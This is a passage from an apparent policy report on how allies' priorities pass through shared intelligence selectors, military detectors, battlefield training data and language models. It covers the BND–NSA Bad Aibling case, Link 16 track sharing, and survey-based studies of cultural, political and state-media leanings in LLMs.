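| Costs of a false alarm and a miss | Probability that justifies an alert | Score to wait for where 20% are hostile | Score to wait for where 2% are hostile |
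|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (supplier) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 4 and 1 (coastal state) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Even a user that weighs mistakes exactly as the supplier does should therefore raise the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.75. If it keeps the threshold at 0.2, it will receive alerts about boats with a 2% chance of being hostile, the same chance as a boat picked at random.

This correction assumes that the two places differ only in their mix of boats, not in how hostile or harmless boats look to the sensors. That would fail if the enemy used different craft in the coastal state's waters, or if the local fishing boats looked more like attack boats than the supplier's did. The user also has to know its own base rate, which can change quickly. A system tuned for a 2% base rate will respond too slowly in the week when the enemy attacks. A cautious state might accept more false alarms in peacetime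 for that reason.

A partner's system can fill a screen with unwanted alerts because the base rate is different in the user's waters or because the supplier weighs the costs of errors differently. Only the second cause reflects the supplier's priorities, so complaints about false alarms are weak evidence that those priorities were passed on. Investigators would first have to correct the scores for the local base rate and then check whether the remaining alerts still fit the supplier's error costs better than the user's.

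### American search terms at a German station

The most fully documented public case of one ally's filter running inside another's system is Bad Aibling, a signals intelligence station in Bavaria that collects satellite communications. The United States gave up the station in 2004, and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, took over the antennas. Under a 2002 agreement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied search terms for the station and received the results.

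A search term is usually an email address, a phone number or a similar identifier. The system picks out a communication only if it contains at least one term on the list, so whoever writes the list decides what the system picks out. According to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015), the NSA had supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet terms by 2013. The second figure is high partly because one email address can have up to about 20 technical spellings, each counted as a separate term.

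A Bundestag inquiry into NSA spying asked to see the terms that the BND had rejected. The German government refused, but let Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, examine them. In his report to the Bundestag (2015), Graulich counted 39,082 rejected terms from 2005 to March 2015, or roughly one in 200 of those the Americans had supplied. Of the terms not rejected by mistake, more than two thirds concerned government bodies in EU countries.

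The BND's checks show how a user's own filter can miss a partner's priorities. From June 2008, an automatic filter tested each term in three stages. The first looked for obvious German features, such as the country code +49 or an address ending in .de. The second checked the term against a list of foreign numbers and addresses that the BND knew belonged to people or companies protected by the German constitution. The third looked for conflicts with "German interests", a phrase nobody had defined.

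Graulich did not doubt the filter's technical reliability, but it caught only what the BND had programmed it to catch, and for years that did not include European governments in general. Most EU-related rejections date from August 2013 or later, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made NSA spying a scandal. By then, 87% of the rejected terms for European governments had been active for more than 100 days, and another 12% for a shorter time. The filter was stricter about Germans, and it rejected terms it could not assign to any country. Even so, at least 401 identifiers belonging to people or organisations under German protection had been active for a while before the BND recognised them. The BND treated missing a German as a serious error, but hardly counted it as a mistake when the filter missed a European ministry.

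German staff were better at screening terms when they could see why the Americans wanted them. Phone numbers came with short American descriptions. At the end of 2005, these descriptions led staff to notice numbers belonging to the European aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter, and the BND blocked all 74 within weeks. The internet terms also had reasons attached, but only the NSA could read them because the two services used different database systems. Graulich writes that for the German side, this was the same as having no reasons at all. He recommends that agreements of this kind require a reason for every term, and that no joint project begin until both sides' software can display the reasons.

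Bad Aibling comes closer to meeting this report's test for transmission than any other case in this section. It clearly meets the second condition, that the data carry the priority, because the search terms showed what the NSA wanted to know. The first condition is less certain. The agreement allowed spying on European targets only for a few specific topics, and a German Chancellery official testified that European governments were not among the goals the government had set for the BND. But the PKGr, the Bundestag committee that oversees the intelligence services, heard in October 2015 that the BND had also run its own search terms relating to EU and NATO states, so at least some people in the service already had similar interests.

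On the third condition, the station searched for addresses that the BND removed once it noticed them, which suggests that the BND would not have chosen them itself. The BND told Graulich that it generally could not tell whether the rejected terms had led to any interceptions, because the system stored the results only temporarily. The antennas were pointed at satellite links from crisis regions such as Afghanistan, so a minister's address would produce a match only if the minister was in touch with someone there.

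Graulich's report is inconsistent about who read the results. According to one passage, the BND's own analysts received a copy, but according to another, results from American terms generally went only to the NSA. If the analysts received copies, their understanding of the world depended partly on American choices. If they did not, American priorities affected what a German antenna collected without influencing any German assessment. Either way, the case does not fit the description of open control, because the BND did not know about many of the choices it was carrying out.

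The NSA did not take up Graulich's informal offer to talk, so its account is missing. Lawfare reports that the inquiry concentrated on German agencies because of practical and legal limits on gathering evidence about the NSA. As far as BND staff could remember, the Americans themselves had proposed the clause restricting European targets. Graulich concludes that the breaches did not arise from an American objection to the rule.

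German law has since become stricter. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) requires the BND to check a partner's search terms and the resulting matches thoroughly before passing them on automatically. The court also held that the BND may use its powers for a foreign service only if that service's interests are comparable to the BND's own legitimate interests and compatible with German foreign and security policy.

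### Echoes that Link 16 leaves out

At Bad Aibling, one ally told another what to look for, but allies can also influence what others see by leaving things out of the information they share. NATO forces exchange positions and targets over a secure data network called Link 16. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* explains that each radar must first turn its echoes, or "plots", into confirmed targets, or "tracks", because raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s, when the network was developed. The sender shares only the tracks and discards echoes it can't confidently identify, even though they might have revealed a target when combined with another sensor's data.

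When allies set reporting thresholds based on error costs, they can miss an object that their combined data would show is probably hostile. Suppose that two ships see the same faint object in waters where 2% of objects are hostile. A hostile object is ten times as likely as a harmless one to produce the echo that each ship receives. Each echo alone raises the odds that the object is hostile from 1 to 49 to 10 to 49, or a probability of about 17%. Both ships share only objects above 20%, so each crew applies its threshold correctly and neither reports the object. If they had pooled their echoes, and if their errors were unrelated, the odds would have been 100 to 49, or about 67%.

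Sharing only tracks could pass on one ally's priorities, because the recipient sees only what the sender decided was worth reporting. A frigate crew used to ignoring small, slow objects may never report the drone that worries its neighbour. But ECFR does not describe a decision that changed as a result. Limited computing power restricted the sharing of raw data, and there is no sign that any member wanted to impose its priorities. This is also not open control, since no government is withholding permission.

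Newer systems can avoid the problem. Delta, the Ukrainian command system that ECFR contrasts with Link 16, takes in raw radar returns, drone footage and intercepted signals and combines them in data centres. The software that combines the data then decides what to ignore, instead of each radar. An army that adopts such a system from a partner will lose fewer faint echoes, but it will depend on one supplier's threshold instead of many suppliers' thresholds.

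### Permission to use the data

Britain and France supplied Ukraine with the Storm Shadow cruise missile (the French version is called SCALP). US arms export rules covered its mission-planning software and data, so Ukraine needed Washington's approval for some uses. ECFR reports that Ukraine at first could not fire the missiles at targets inside Russia's internationally recognised territory.

This is open control, because the United States imposed a limit that all the governments involved knew about and that would have applied whatever the planning data contained. It would have been transmission if, for example, Ukrainian planners had been free to choose any target but had avoided some because American data exaggerated the air defences around them. ECFR's account doesn't describe anything like that. The case does show that a state can veto the use of weapons it didn't deliver, since two European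 governments supplied the missiles to Ukraine and the United States decided where they could be used.

The US openly controls the F-35's mission data files through its rule on where developers produce them and its power to withhold them. The choice of radars in a file could also carry priorities, but no published test compares what pilots do with two different files, so there is no evidence yet that a partner's file has changed a decision.

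### Training data from Ukraine and AUKUS

In these cases, allies shared finished lists, tracks or files. Some now also share data that each can use to train its own models. The supplier then no longer sets the threshold, but it may still have chosen the categories, places and labels.

Ukraine opened battlefield data to its allies in 2026, becoming a supplier to much richer countries. Developments Today's *A World-First Data Sharing Initiative*, a secondhand account based on Defense News reporting, describes datasets on how AI-assisted targeting works under electronic interference, how well image recognition works on real battlefields and how well software predicts enemy behaviour. The allies' own training data come mostly from simulations, exercises and historical records. The article also mentions a framework for continuing exchange and the need to remove sensitive details, but it does not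 specify the categories, who labelled the data or what conditions recipients must accept. Its claims about faster development are predictions.

The data could still raise both of the problems described above. Ukraine's soldiers are fighting for their country's survival and have good reason to treat an unidentified drone as hostile. If the labels reflect that judgement, an ally that trains on them will adopt it too. An ally at peace also faces far fewer hostile drones, so it would need to correct for the lower base rate before trusting a score. Neither problem is a reason to refuse the data, because an ally can keep the images and have its own analysts relabel them. A small ministry may not have the time or people to do so.

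Kot and colleagues reviewed the policies of NATO and eight states, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They found that only Germany, Britain and the United States had published policies that gave them some control over battlefield data. Germany's policy covers only a combat aircraft it is developing with France and Spain. Britain requires contractors to share data from their tests but does not specify whether anyone may use that data to build new AI systems. Only the United States had a policy for using battlefield data to develop AI, and unresolved questions about intellectual property severely weakened it.

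Most of the policies concentrate on compatible data and common quality standards. These help one ally's software open another's files, but a file can meet every technical standard and still label a coastal gun as a truck. The supplier may also be a company. Kot and colleagues warn that private firms now lead the collection and management of battlefield data, and argue that defence ministries should take over that role. They compare such data to a club's facilities, because one member's use doesn't reduce what is left for the others, but the manager can exclude outsiders. The manager exercises open control by setting the conditions of entry, but the labels in the data could also influence members who have accepted every condition.

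Vasankari proposes that armed forces instead develop their own models together through federated learning. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, so the raw data never leave the country. The participants would still have to agree on categories. In the most common version of the method, each participant's changes count in proportion to how much data it has. An ally with 90% of the examples would therefore have 90% of the influence on the shared model, regardless of the alliance's voting rules.

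In a joint statement in December 2023, the defence ministers of the AUKUS security partnership (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) announced common AI algorithms to process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating devices that aircraft drop into the sea to listen for submarines. The algorithms are for several systems, including the P-8A patrol aircraft. The ministers said the aim was to make fuller and timely use of large volumes of data to improve the hunt for submarines. They did not say who labels the recordings, which submarines have their own category or how the algorithms weigh a false alarm against a miss.

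The three countries might well want different answers to the last of these. A false alarm can send an aircraft and its limited stock of sonobuoys to an empty patch of ocean, which matters more to a country with a small fleet. The partners could still share one detector and each set its own alarm threshold, provided that the developers keep error costs out of the training and each country has a good idea of how common hostile submarines are in its own waters.

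## Whose values general-purpose models express

A detector's priorities come from its categories, its labels and the weight given to each type of error. A general-purpose model answers questions on almost any subject, and no single setting records its priorities. Researchers therefore look for value skew, a systematic tendency of a model's answers to match the values of some populations or states more than others. Most put opinion survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of people in many countries.

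### From survey answers to a distance

Most of the questions come from two surveys. The World Values Survey interviews representative samples of adults around the world about religion, family, politics and trust. Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys ask about politics, technology and international affairs. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines 2,556 multiple-choice questions from both.

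For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option and the share of people in a country who chose it. They defined similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of numbers:

similarity = 1 − √( ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*) )

*p* is the model's probability for an option, *q* is the country's share, *m* is the average of the two, and Σ sums over all the options. With logarithms to base 2, similarity is 1 when the model and the country match exactly and 0 when they have no answer in common. A country's score is its average similarity over all the questions.

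One of the questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the averages are 0.213 for the economy and 0.787 for democracy. The two sums are then 0.267 and 0.145, half their total is 0.206, and the square root of that is 0.454. The similarity is therefore about 0.55. The same calculation for two other countries gives lower scores:

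| Country | People choosing a strong economy | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 |

The United States is the closest country to the model on this question, but it is not very close. Americans resemble Russians (similarity 0.63) more than they resemble the model. This is because the model put almost all its probability on one answer, while people in every country disagreed with each other. A ranking of countries by similarity can therefore show which population is closest even when the model does not answer much like any of them.

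Other studies use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which reduces answers to ten survey questions to two numbers. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and trust. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. These studies compare a model with a country by measuring the straight-line distance between their positions on the map.

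A large distance between a model's answers and a country's majority views is not necessarily a fault, because some national majorities may reject human rights principles. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, compared five models' answers with Western values and checked them against those principles.

### The first studies

Durmus and colleagues tested one model, built by their employer, Anthropic. Anthropic had trained it mostly on English text, and most of the people who rated its answers were North Americans. When the researchers used the surveys' own wording, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish made little difference. Its Russian answers were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian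 opinion.

Asking the model how someone from Russia would respond moved its answers towards Russian opinion, but sometimes too far. About 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. A ministry that used such a model to predict another country's public opinion could end up relying on a stereotype.

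*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampling 1,000 answers to each, and compared the results with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations for which the study had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers tended to resemble a nation's less the further its culture was from America's (a correlation of −0.70 between distance and similarity).

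Atari and colleagues describe the populations that GPT resembled as WEIRD, short for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. But similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85 for each), so the data don't show whether GPT leaned towards American culture or towards rich countries in general. That difference matters for an alliance because many of America's allies are rich too.

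Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on the cultural map with 107 countries and territories. All five leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The paper lists the three nearest neighbours for four of the models, and the United States is never among them. These American models were closer to several European populations than to the American one, so a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to whose average opinion its model will match.

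Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer to those of 71% of the countries and territories. The distance to Jordan, which had been the farthest country by default, fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance to Finland, which had been the closest, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

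### Answers that change with the wording

These studies rely on multiple-choice questions, which people rarely put to a chatbot. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and has no neutral option. When they were not told to pick an answer, four of the ten models tested never picked one, and the model that picked most often did so for about three quarters of the statements. In a sample of 100 responses without a valid answer, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier researchers who used the test had forced the models to choose.

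Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Röttger and colleagues worded the same request to GPT-3.5 in ten ways, asking for its "view", "opinion", "thoughts" and so on. Its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. However, both models tested this way, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout.

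Later work suggests that this lean extends beyond those two old models. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of every statement. Larger models consistently leaned further towards the libertarian left, although results varied considerably between languages and model families.

How the options are presented can matter as much as how the question is worded. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions and varied only whether the options ran in ascending or descending order and whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than one standard deviation across 15 countries, the study's measure of the typical difference between countries.

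Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. On a scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask, and that it is a mistake to treat them as deep-seated biases.

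A preference that appears only when a model has to choose could still reach a commander, because the coastal state's officer who asks for enemy units in order of threat also rules out a neutral answer. But anyone testing for such a preference must first remove the effect of how the question is presented. Suppose a model ranks missiles above guns 80% of the time when the question lists missiles first and 40% of the time when it lists guns first. The average is 60%, a modest lean towards missiles. A test that used only one order would have shown either a strong lean towards missiles or a slight one towards guns.

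In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the cultural-map study with 12 models from American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. For each model and question, they measured how much the answer varied across ten random repeats and across 30 versions of the instructions. They added the two and divided the total by the spread of average answers between models. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the result was above 1, meaning that the noise in a model's answer was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the average distance Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and a country.

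The 42% is easy to overinterpret. Nguyen and Ahmad divide by the spread between models, so a question on which all models lean the same way can fail their test even if the lean is strong. The test therefore shows whether researchers can tell one model from another, but gives little evidence of whether the models as a group differ from, say, Jordanians.

All ten models that answered every question landed in the self-expressive half of the map, including the four from Chinese developers. Making the instructions friendlier or more combative tended to push the models further in that direction, so the neutral tone did not create the shared lean. The results do not support claims about a model's precise position, such as that it is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, and nine of their 12 models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer.

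The other two models could not be placed on the map because Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers, refused to answer one about national pride. Contested questions like these separate cultures on the map the most, so training a model to avoid controversy also makes its values harder to measure.

### Larger models answering for a country

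Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four much larger models on 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries. They first asked each question in English without naming a country, and measured how far the models' answers were from each country's on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances averaged between 0.31 and 0.37. The researchers then asked again in each country's language, using four prompts. The table shows the average change, where positive numbers mean the answers moved closer to the country's.

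| Model | Language only | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

As in the 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, changing the language alone did not help much. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and a sixteenth for Claude. Part of the gap could not close because each model gave only one answer per question. If a country is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from the country's.

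The improvement was greatest on religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult, and these are closer to what a government would want to know about a partner. In all four models, stating the user's country produced smaller gains than asking for a prediction.

Tsai, Chan and Hsiao also found a bias towards WEIRD populations, but models represented East Asia and Russia relatively well too. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models placed different countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale, while the real survey values were more spread out. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares models' portrayals with successive rounds of the World Values Survey. As its title indicates, models are better at placing a society relative to others than at tracking how its values have changed,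 so a planner could receive a convincing description of a partner's public that is years out of date.

### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) inferred models' views from how they described people rather than from questionnaires. The study, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, covers 19 models and 3,991 politically relevant people, including politicians, soldiers, activists and writers. The researchers asked each model to describe each person, without asking for an opinion, in each of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) that the model supports. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for example,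 described the NSA leaker Edward Snowden and then rated its own text as neutral.

The researchers tagged each person by political position, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They compared each model's average rating for the people under each of the 61 tags.

The models' ratings of people differed clearly by the developer's region. Western models were more favourable than others to people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly negative about critics of China. Russian models were more favourable to people associated with nationalisation and with Russia or the Soviet Union. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and rated people associated with human rights and equality lower, though there were only two such models, Jais and Silma.

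The language of the prompt had a broadly similar effect, even within the same models. Chinese prompts produced harsher descriptions of China's critics, and Russian prompts produced a more critical view of the West. English, French and Spanish prompts gave results close to one another, with more favourable descriptions of people who support human rights, environmental protection and the European Union.

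Buyl and colleagues combined the two effects by comparing American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to those who stood for national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to those associated with central planning.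 The two also differed in how favourable they were to the United States and Europe relative to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market, while Alibaba has international ambitions. A state that buys an American or Chinese model is therefore also choosing among companies whose models differ politically.

One weakness of the method is that each model rated its own text, so a model that reads praise into neutral sentences would appear to have written praise. The study also groups American and European models into one Western bloc, so a Dutch or Polish ministry cannot use its regional results to judge how far an American model departs from European views. One result hints at a difference between American and European models. Teuken, a small German model whose makers wanted it to reflect European values, stood well apart from the others when prompted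 in French or Spanish.

In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects of these differences could be relatively small in isolation but substantial given how widely people are likely to use the models. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what causes the differences, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

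### World leaders and disputed history

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 states, in English and in Mandarin. The questions came from real opinion polls, for instance whether the respondent approves of how the leader handles the economy. Scores run from −1 for complete disapproval to +1 for complete approval. Subtracting the average score of authoritarian leaders from that of democratic ones gives each model's preference for democratic leaders:

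| Model | Developer's country | Preference in English | Preference in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
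| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, the two Chinese models preferred democratic leaders about as much as the American models did. In Mandarin, the preference shrank for six of the eight models but grew slightly for Gemini and Grok. All eight rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. For this question, the language of the prompt predicted the answer better than the developer's nationality did. Two allies using the same model could therefore get different assessments of the same leader because their staff write in different languages.

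This is compatible with the finding by Wedgwood and colleagues that language alone hardly brought answers closer to a population's. Their models did change their answers when the language changed, but not consistently toward the views of the people who speak it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offered no neutral option, asked about each leader only once per model and language, and excluded refusals, which were common with Claude and Grok. In a separate test that did not mention politics, they asked the models to name role models for 222 nationalities. The models often named political figures, of whom 36% were authoritarian when the question was in English and 42% when it was in Mandarin. Claude named Fidel Castro, for example, and Gemini named Bashar al-Assad. This was partly because the models took "role model" to mean a historically important person. When the researchers defined the term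 as someone who benefits society, the models named authoritarian figures less often but still named some.

Disputes between states are closer to the subject of alliances. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, wrote neutral summaries of 109 disputed historical events, each with two opposing national accounts. The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. The models could choose one account or answer that both were equally correct or both were wrong. For the American and Chinese accounts, the researchers first left out the countries' names and then added them:

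| Model | Chose American account, unnamed | Chose Chinese account, unnamed | Chose American account, named | Chose Chinese account, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 71% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 24% | 14% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 24% |

GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, chose the American account in 71% of cases when the countries were not named, but in only 14% when they were. With the countries named, it most often answered that both sides were equally correct. A buyer who tested it only with named countries would have thought it fairly neutral and missed how strongly it favoured the American account when they were not named.

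When the researchers attached the wrong country's name to each account, models often answered that both were wrong. Llama's share of such answers rose from 5% to 76%. The models were therefore responding to more than the name of a favoured country, and may have detected the mismatch between accounts and labels.

These percentages come from only 14 events, each with three answers per model. Salnikov and colleagues also had no independent standard of accuracy, so a model may have chosen an American account because it was better supported or better written. Language models drafted some of the accounts, which the researchers checked and edited. The results show that models can differ greatly over the same dispute, but they do not measure how much of the difference is bias.

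### Default leanings and the user's influence

Salnikov and colleagues also told each model to answer as a Chinese patriot. All four then chose the Chinese account in at least 93% of cases, including GPT-4o-mini, which had chosen it in 19% without that instruction. Asking the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes had little effect. Users can replace a model's default leaning with a specific one much more easily than they can remove it.

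Researchers disagree about whether models have stable values. Mazeika and colleagues describe value systems that emerge within models, whereas Khan and colleagues describe responses that depend on how someone asks. If a stable value is one that produces the same choice whatever the wording and instructions, the evidence favours Khan and colleagues. But a supplier's priority can affect a user state without being that stable, as long as it recurs in the kinds of prompts the state's staff write. The self-expressive lean on the cultural map meets that weaker standard for English survey questions, since it persisted across tones, wordings and developers. None of these surveys had a model rank military threats, so they cannot establish whether an American model would rank missiles above guns.

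Users may also influence answers without meaning to. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them adjusted their answers towards the user's political bias. If the same happens with military questions, an officer who mentions a worry about coastal guns might get a list with the guns at the top. A test that used only neutral prompts would then overestimate the supplier's influence on that officer, and the officer could mistake his or her own opinion for independent confirmation.

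## Where a model's geopolitical leanings come from

A model can pick up a geopolitical leaning in pretraining, from the text it learns to predict, or in post-training, from the answers its developers reward. If leanings come mostly from pretraining text, a user state will gain little by changing supplier, because many models learn from the same web pages. If post-training adds them, the state could take a base model and do the post-training itself. Outsiders struggle to tell the effects of the two stages apart because, as Buyl and colleagues note, a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules.

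### State media in the training text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that text alone can shift a model's politics. The researchers further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right, and gave each model the Political Compass Test before and after. The models generally moved towards the leaning of the text. On a scale from −10 to 10, where higher scores are more socially conservative, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03, though most shifts were much smaller. The researchers then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions performed about equally well overall but treated some identity groups and news sources differently, so the text's leaning also affected tasks that don't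 involve giving an opinion.

Governments produce a great deal of text that web crawlers can collect for free. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text matching 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, shared long runs of words with these articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

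Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for signs that they had been trained on state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test how scripted news affects a model, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on random Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same kind of English post-training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an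 autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 web pages said it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The experiment shows that scripted news can cause this shift, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, so each new article counted for more.

The commercial models behaved as this explanation predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after both were translated into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for other subjects. Waight and colleagues also examined 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of their language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more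 favourably models described its government in its own language than in English. Ordinary patriotic writing could explain some of this correlation. The audited models were American, so an American supplier may pass on a third state's priorities that neither the supplier nor the user state would endorse.

State media make up a tiny part of most web data but a large part of the data in some small languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state outlets in FineWeb, another open dataset. The share was 0.2% for Chinese and 1.0% for Russian, but 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. Their Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX because they counted by website and missed copies on other sites. Counting only the 12% of CulturaX matches that came from known government and news sites would also give about 0.2%, though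 such close agreement between different datasets may be partly luck.

State media fell from 0.36% of English-language pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% to 93%. These figures apply the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, which counts the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, as controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, since pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. A public broadcaster that blocks crawlers also gives up influence over the models its own government may later buy.

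Models can also take in state media after training, when they look up documents to answer a question. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that retrieving a country's state media moved answers towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

Developers can remove some of this material before pretraining. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose makers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their data. They did this partly in response to a network of more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network, whose main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. Deciding what to filter is a political judgement, so even a leaning that comes from pretraining can reflect a supplier's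 choices.

### Seven models before and after post-training

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) challenge the idea that geopolitical leanings come mainly from pretraining. They tested seven model families from seven developers: Qwen, Baichuan, Yi and GLM from China, Llama and Gemma from the United States, and Mistral from France. They compared each family's base model with the chat model its developer made from it, so the main difference between the two was post-training.

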